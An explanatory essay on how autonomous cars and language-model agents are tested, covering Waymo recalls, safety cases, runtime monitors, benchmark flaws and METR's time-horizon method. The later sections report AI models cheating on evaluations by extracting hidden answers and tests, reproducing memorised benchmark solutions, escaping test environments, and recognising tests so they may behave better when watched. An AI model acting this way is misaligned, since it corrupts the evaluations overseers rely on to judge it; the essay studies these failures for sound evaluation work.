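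NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fault, which meant that Waymo's cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. It came to light after a car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim measure. These changes reduced the number of floods the cars would meet but did not make them stop for one, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

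The hand-signal fault did cause a collision. A car stopped when a police officer directed it to, but then other traffic hid the officer from view, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. A test in which the officer stayed visible would have missed the fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished correcting the fault on 6 November.

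### Which miles still count after a change

The 3/n bound assumes that every mile carries the same risk, and each of these changes can break that assumption. The August 2025 release made cars mishandle school buses that earlier versions had waited for. Freeways brought ramp closures, which surface streets don't have. A new city can flood more often, and a new vehicle's differently placed cameras give the networks different images.

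Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a test result holds only for the precisely defined conditions from which testers drew random samples, and that testers must draw those samples after training. By this strict standard, miles driven before a network is retrained do not count toward a safety claim for the retrained network.

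Waymo instead combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for a statistical comparison, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a feature such as emergency braking. These are fair reasons for using the total to measure the fleet's effect on road safety, but they don't show that the current release is safe. If one release covered 5% of the miles and had ten times the usual rate of serious crashes, the expected number of serious crashes across all releases would rise only from three to about four.

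Waymo responds that it approves new software by testing each candidate release against set criteria, not by relying on miles already driven. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials and phased road tests before Waymo enters a new city. In Waymo's view, the crash record shows that this process works and should give similar results elsewhere.

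That is a reasonable argument, but it changes what counts as a trial. If the record is evidence about a process for approving releases, n is the number of releases, not the number of miles. Even 20 releases without a serious fault would leave up to a 14% chance, at 95% confidence, that the next one has such a fault, and the August 2025 release already counts as a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference offers a compromise in which the old miles support the initial confidence in a new version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that extends the reasoning to changes in the car or its use. An assessor still has to judge how similar the old and new versions are, and there is no accepted measure of that for a retrained network.

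Developers can also release software gradually and watch the first cars closely. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and a new release runs on a tenth of it for two weeks. If nobody is injured in those 800,000 miles, the injury crash rate is below about 3.75 per million miles, which is roughly the human benchmark. Two weeks can therefore rule out a release that is clearly worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries. Confirming that the release is as good as Waymo's earlier software, which had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would take 4.5 million miles without an injury, but an equally good release would average three injury crashes over that distance.

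## Driving-system companies and their regulators: what counts as evidence

Waymo publishes its mileage and describes how it approves new software, which is unusual among companies that build driving systems. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about how other companies decide that a system is ready. The researchers spoke to nine practitioners, one from each of nine companies in six countries. Five work for carmakers with more than 10,000 employees. The others include a tester at a testing-service provider and the managing director of a firm with at most ten staff. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts and inspected no test records. The interview questions were about testing, so the answers can't show how much of a company's confidence comes from other sources.

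### How nine companies test

The interviewees' companies mostly test with scenarios, which they take from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded drives and programs that generate new ones. Eight of the nine described "X-in-the-loop" testing, in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones:

- **Model in the loop:** a simulated version of the design drives a simulated car.
- **Software in the loop:** the actual program drives a simulated car.
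- **Hardware in the loop:** the program runs on the car's own computer, which receives artificial sensor signals.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real car moves, but some or all of its surroundings are simulated.

Proving grounds and public roads come after these. Each stage tests the same amount of the product, but later stages rely less on simulation. Running the complete driving program in a simulated car is therefore already a system-level test.

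The interviewees choose a stage based on what they need to find out. A simulator with simple graphics can show whether the car gives way at a junction, but not how shadows affect its cameras. One interviewee said that networks can behave differently once engineers convert them to run on a car's smaller computer. The engineers then have to test the converted network in simulation again, so each trained network counts as at least two versions in the cost formula.

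The published account mentions neither proofs about networks nor neuron coverage. When the interviewees talk about coverage, they mean coverage of scenarios.

### What limits them

Song and colleagues sorted the interviewees' complaints into 13 challenges, some of which concern the resources that testing requires. Two interviewees said that limited time, limited equipment and development schedules restrict how much they can test. Another described the work needed before a full-vehicle test can begin, such as installing positioning devices, cameras and equipment that reads the car's internal signals.

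Failures that engineers can't reliably reproduce are also expensive to diagnose. If a fault appears in one of every 200 attempts, engineers need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. On a real car, each attempt requires a vehicle and a crew, and diagnosing the fault may involve several suppliers. The interviewees knew of no general solution.

The other main difficulty is deciding when to stop testing, and more computers would not remove it. No interviewee reported an established method for telling whether scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough situations. Interviewees rely on a mixture of requirements set beforehand, coverage figures, mileage targets, comparisons with human drivers, experience and the time available. Song and colleagues conclude that judging whether the evidence is sufficient is a more fundamental problem than producing more of it. The two problems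 overlap, because a company that could run every scenario would have fewer doubts about which ones it had left out, though it would still have to know whether the simulator was accurate.

### Why carmakers leave some academic methods unused

In a study published two months earlier, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one carmaker to judge academic research. They don't name the company, though two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

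| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How does an end-to-end design change verification? | 4.4 |
| How can a company argue that its testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can it show that a simulator is credible? | 4.2 |
| How can it reuse safety evidence after retraining and updates? | 3.8 |
| How should it handle an infinite range of scenarios? | 3.2 |

The question most directly about scale ranked near the bottom. With five raters, though, two people with strong views could account for the gap between 4.4 and 3.2.

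The researchers searched for work on the two top questions and narrowed 1,389 papers to 17. Sixteen of these are about generating dangerous scenarios, and one is about completeness. They kept only papers explicitly about end-to-end systems, so the count exaggerates the shortage, but the imbalance is still large.

Twenty-one practitioners discussed the 17 papers and found most of them relevant. They said the company already used techniques similar to one of them, subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into less rare steps. Suppose A₁ means that the gap to another car falls below 10 metres, A₂ below 5 and A₃ below 2, and A₄ means a collision. Then

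*P(collision) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₂) × P(A₄ given A₃)*

If each of the four factors is one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in 10,000. A tester can estimate each factor from about 500 runs, starting each step with small variations of the runs that reached the previous one. That takes 2,000 runs in total, in which ordinary random sampling would probably produce no collision. Like importance sampling, this method estimates a failure rate if the scenarios follow the frequencies of real traffic. The practitioners had reservations because realistic scenarios have a very large number of settings.

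They had three main reasons for not adopting other methods:

- **Realism.** They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and suspected that a program rewarded only for violations would produce implausible traffic. They also doubted that a real camera would ever record the pixel changes that another method adds to video. By contrast, they took an attack with printed T-shirts seriously, because they had seen clothing colours cause pedestrians to be missed.
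- **Complexity.** A method that generates video of dangerous situations for several cameras looked promising, but it chains together several models that engineers would have to fit into their existing tools.
- **Infrastructure.** Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't yet alter freely, so a program that needs to change them has little to work on.

Academic comparisons mostly count the failures a method finds in a fixed time. These practitioners also wanted to know whether a failure could happen on a road and whether their own tools could run the test. They asked for a common framework for comparing methods, which doesn't yet exist.

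### What approval asks for

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted international rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules have two versions with different legal force. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can choose to adopt.

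UN News (2026) expected the binding version of the regulation to take effect within about a month, but in a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and gave countries six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The list of contents in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and the account of the draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) show how much of the required evidence comes from tests:

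| Requirement | What it involves | Is it a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for safety from development to operation, with regular independent audits | No, it is an inspection of the company |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk | No, but much of its evidence comes from tests |
| Validation | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Yes |
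| Simulator credibility | Evidence that simulation results can be trusted, and where they can't | Partly, since it needs comparison with physical tests |
| Checks by the authority | Demonstrations, audits or additional tests | Partly |
| Monitoring in service | Investigating and reporting safety-related events after release | No, it is observation of real use |

The UN's rules for automated driving contain no fixed list of tests and no numerical pass mark. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. The UN's rules for driver assistance, reproduced in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still have an annex of physical test specifications.

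According to Inside Global Tech, manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody has crash rates for careful drivers alone, so no number of test miles can show this directly. Manufacturers have to use other evidence, such as comparisons with all drivers and results in scenarios that a careful driver would handle.

The authority can run its own tests to check the argument. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors would choose scenarios based on the system's design, its operating conditions and the claims in its safety case. The tests could be virtual, and could go beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed the car for. If an assessor instead picked 30 of the manufacturer's reported passes at random and reproduced them all, the assessor could conclude from the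 3/n bound, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of the reported passes were wrong. This would be a useful check on the manufacturer's records, but it would not test scenarios the manufacturer never ran.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance in July 2026. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance.

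### Aviation and defence

Civil aviation has stricter standards than driving and requires evidence besides test results. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised each condition that can affect a decision in the code. Neither method works for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its parameters rather than its code.

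The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that replaces these links with what it calls learning assurance. Applicants must show that their data represent the intended operating conditions, document the training, verify the trained network, and verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, for the same purpose.

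EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data than in its tests. A standard result for n test cases drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality, gives with 95% confidence

*true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)*

For 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Catastrophic failures on large passenger aircraft have to stay below about one per billion flight hours. No practical number of images would narrow the margin enough to establish a rate that low, so designers have to make sure that a single wrong answer from a network can't cause a catastrophe.

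United States defence guidance puts more emphasis on testing. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life, because retraining and new surroundings can change how the system behaves.

### Why test results need an argument

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, requires a safety case to include an argument that its evidence is complete enough to support its claims, because a list of passed tests doesn't show why those tests were the right ones.

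SMIRK's 25 simulated scenarios show what an argument adds. An engineer who wants to conclude that SMIRK prevents collisions has to write down the steps in between:

1. SMIRK began emergency braking in all 25 scenarios.
2. If it begins emergency braking, it avoids the collision.
3. The 25 scenarios represent the conditions in which people will use it.

The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios, which refutes the second step. The third step is doubtful because the scenarios guarantee coverage only of pairs of conditions. Running the same 25 scenarios a thousand times would fix neither problem, but a reviewer could spot both in an afternoon. This is the best reason for regulators to put the safety case at the centre of approval.

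But a safety case can also make a weak conclusion look rigorous. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. For learned components, there is no agreed way to fill in the third step of the SMIRK argument. One interviewee draws such arguments as diagrams and still finds it hard to say what "safe enough" means in the claim at the top.

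### A simple monitor that overrules the network

Another response is to make the system depend less on the network. Engineers put a small, ordinary program between the network and the car's controls. The program passes on the network's commands while they are safe and otherwise hands control to a simple fallback, such as braking. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

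A monitor for following another car can use a distance rule that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, published in 2017. It assumes the worst behaviour from both cars: the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the network accelerates as hard as it can until the monitor reacts. The smallest safe gap is then

*d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)*

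where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the time before the brakes respond, a is the car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking the fallback can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 6 and B is 8. The following car covers 10.25 metres before it begins to brake, by which time it has reached 21 metres per second, and needs another 36.75 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 47 − 25 = 22 metres. Several times a second, the monitor does the following:

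1. It reads both speeds and the gap.
2. It calculates d.
3. If the gap is at least d, it passes the network's command to the car.
4. If the gap is smaller, it discards the command and brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again.

A few lines of school physics are enough to prove that a car that starts with a safe gap will not hit the car ahead, whatever the network does, as long as the measurements and assumptions are right. The proof holds for a network of any size, even one that fails every model-level test, and engineers don't have to redo it after retraining.

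The proof still depends on its assumptions. If engineers assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the safe gap shrinks to 13.7 metres, but the proof no longer holds when a driver brakes harder. The more cautious value requires a 22-metre gap, which other drivers will often move into, making the car brake. Braking is also a poor fallback if another vehicle is close behind. The proof covers only collisions with the car ahead, so a monitor for junctions or pedestrians needs different rules and more assumptions about what people will do.

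### The monitor's own perception

The strongest objection is that the first step of the loop depends on an accurate position for the other car. If a network estimating the gap from camera images is 10% too high, a true gap of 20 metres is recorded as 22 and the monitor doesn't intervene. If the car ahead then brakes as hard as assumed, the following car hits it at almost 5 metres per second. If the network misses the other car entirely, the monitor has no gap to check. In either case the proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, and only tests of the network can show how often that happens.

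Radar and laser scanners measure distance without a learned component, which makes the objection weaker for a car straight ahead. But the system still needs a way to tell which measurements matter. SMIRK needed a network as well as radar because the car should brake for people and not for every object in its path. Its second network, a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, made the system miss many more pedestrians, which the team discovered only by testing.

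Monitors work best where a sensor directly measures the quantity that has to stay within limits, such as a drone's height or a car's speed. A monitor that needs learned perception still makes testing easier. Its task is narrower, such as detecting whether anything solid is in the car's path and how far away it is, so the test oracle is easier to define. Engineers can also leave the monitor's network unchanged while they retrain the main one, so its model-level test results stay valid as long as the sensors and driving conditions stay the same.

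## Language-model agents: testing the model, its harness and its environment

Engineers can express a safe gap between vehicles as a formula, which lets a monitor overrule a driving network. They have few such formulas for language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a harness, the software that gives it prompts, memory and tools and runs it through a task. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that it has finished.

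Testers can examine an agent at the same three levels as a car. They can score the model's answers, vary the harness around the model, or run the whole agent for hours on a computer whose files change with every command. The levels are harder to separate than in a car, because developers need some harness even to produce the scores they publish for the model alone.

Proof plays almost no part in verifying language-model agents at any level. Large language models are transformers with billions of parameters, and far smaller ones are already hard to verify. A verifier that could handle this size would still need a property to prove, and nobody has managed to write "fixes the bug the user described" as a formal condition on text. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program written by an agent is correct, and they can verify the ordinary code that blocks an agent's network access, but neither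 proof shows how likely the agent is to succeed at its next task. Sifakis calls AI systems "opaque, empirical, and unpredictable", a description that fits language-model agents much better than it fits ACAS Xu.

### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a collection of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes with the change the developers made in response and the tests they wrote for it. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. It passes if its change makes those tests succeed and doesn't break anything that worked before. The tests seem an excellent oracle because they check the answer automatically.

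The original collection contained many unfair problems. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely quoted scores on this set when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems in the set that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

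In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints in code, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three.

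The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble solving. Even if the other 362 problems are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress. The audit was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong answers, because o3 would probably have passed those problems.

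Some models' training data had also included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem's report doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies across 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some original reports or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

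OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

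The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the developers did or by having seen their solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

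OpenAI has an interest in showing that the tests its models fail are unfair, so an outside check is valuable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post reporting an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25% when tasks with overly lenient tests are excluded, close to the top of that range.

Checking the oracle took a lot of skilled work. The engineers made about 5,100 individual reviews to build SWE-bench Verified, at least 828 to audit it and 1,430 to audit SWE-bench Pro. The automatic tests were supposed to bring J, the cost of judging results in the cost formula, close to zero, but people had to judge the tests instead of the answers, and they have to do so again for every new benchmark. A public coding benchmark loses value once its answers enter training data, whereas labels for pedestrian images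 last for years.

### One model, two harnesses and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

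The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
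|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

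OpenAI had traced the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the low score came from a mismatch between the model and the harness, though each worked as designed. The collisions caused by IEE's integration rules were a similar case.

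ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is the fairer way to compare models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

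A third harness let Astra write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools.

Harness effects are not always this large. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) moved its tests to different software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new software. Two models succeeded significantly more often in the old software, but the overall estimates changed by less than their margins of error. Testers can't know the size of the effect until they have run both. One precaution, described in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, is to reproduce a developer's published score before relying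 on a new setup. A changed harness also counts as a new version in the cost formula, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Results on puzzle games and bug fixes are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure this. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

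METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task, and a program scores the results.
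3. Automated tools and people look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them.
4. A program fits a curve to the results.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program finds the h and b that fit best. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

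Repeated runs matter because success varies between attempts as well as between tasks. In an example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent solves a task half the time, a single run can't show that its results vary, but six runs have a 97% chance of including both a success and a failure.

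### Where the measurement stops working

The fit can locate the 50% point only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. METR's January version has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those. Tasks of 16 hours or more must be rarer still, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

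The uncertainty was already large below that limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her January forecast had been much too cautious. *How to game the METR plot* is more sceptical, arguing that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

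More long tasks would help, but they take a lot of expert time. Timing three people on each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 624 hours, even if everyone succeeded. High reliability is even harder to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks and broken tasks would distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, a perfect agent would score 98%.

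GPT-5.6 Sol raised another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

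| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

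Checking for cheating also slows the test. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR usually needs one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. They have to repeat that review for every new model.

### Open-ended tasks and real work

METR has since moved towards harder, messier tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's evidence on AI research skills, which they describe as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design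 new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. No program can make that assessment, so tests like this need fewer runs but much more expert judgement for each.

Data from real work suggest that tests on tidy tasks overstate what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October figures still imply a 50% horizon of less than about four hours, while METR's strictest count gave Sol more than eleven hours in June. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score the result, and that forecasts built on them greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

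The two horizons don't measure quite the same thing. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, and an OpenAI researcher who knows the code would probably be faster, so a task that counts as eleven hours for METR might count as much less at OpenAI. But Naam's main point is hard to dismiss, since METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. As with simulators, results from tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones.

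### The price of a run

Running the twelve combinations in the ARC-AGI-3 table cost about $358,500, for one model on one benchmark. Running each one six times, as METR does with its tasks, would cost more than $2 million. Human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Paying the roughly 500 people who set the human baseline for one session each would have cost about $57,500 before bonuses, and their results can be reused for every later model.

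*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Testers of the newest models don't necessarily benefit, because they are paying for stronger models on longer tasks. Heavy use of agents is expensive outside tests too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026.

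Safe test environments also make agents more expensive to test. During 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their test environments. Testers therefore need isolated machines, imitations of the websites and services an agent would normally use, and someone to watch for attempts to get out, none of which is necessary for a network that labels photographs. The imitations must be realistic, because an agent that receives an error from every website is not doing the task it would do in real use.

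### Models that recognise tests

A poor imitation of the real environment can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In its evaluation of Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results overstate how well it behaves in use.

The effect on a safety claim is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the tests and never misbehaves in those. If testers see no misbehaviour in n tests, only the other n × (1 − q) tests provide evidence, so the 95% bound on the rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised situations becomes

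*p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))*

With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them as tests (q = 0) and 1% if it recognises 90% (q = 0.9). If the model recognises every test, no number of tests provides any evidence. Testers don't know q. They can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see. It partly credits OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

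### Using AI to test AI

AI systems could take over some of the human review. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro provides a test of this idea. The agents and the engineers chose matching categories in 74% of the cases that the agents flagged. The agents were worse at noticing tests that check too little, reporting this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so the comparison can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445.

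AI judges may make the same mistakes as the model they grade, a weakness they share with differential testing. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds that AI judges' verdicts can vary from run to run. It recommends fixed rules for objective criteria, AI judges for more subjective ones, and human experts in specialised fields. METR similarly uses AI systems to flag suspicious runs and leaves the final decision to people. Its November result suggests that AI systems can't yet take over designing evaluations.

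Adaptive testing needs fewer runs because it chooses each task according to the results so far, as some computerised exams do. On METR's curve, the information that one run gives about the horizon is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of success. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance, so one run near the horizon gives as much information as about twelve runs on very easy tasks. Adaptive testing could therefore shorten evaluations of weaker models considerably. For the strongest models, the informative tasks are the long ones, and METR has too few of them. Each broken task also distorts the result more when the test uses fewer tasks.

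### Testing the product that people will use

Singapore AISI mainly advises testing the complete product in the setting where people will use it. A general model may invent a historical fact, but a customer-service agent built on it may invent a refund policy, or process the wrong refund and report that it processed the right one. Evaluators should use the same access, tools, filters and memory that customers will have, but keep the test isolated from live systems. They should check the agent's steps as well as the final result, and compare what it did with what it claims to have done.

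Following this advice addresses the harness effect, because the tests cover the combination that the customer will get. However, many more versions have to be tested. If a thousand companies build products on one model, they need a thousand sets of tests, and they must repeat them all when the model is replaced. Singapore AISI acknowledges that the results are hard to compare between products, which is why ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness.

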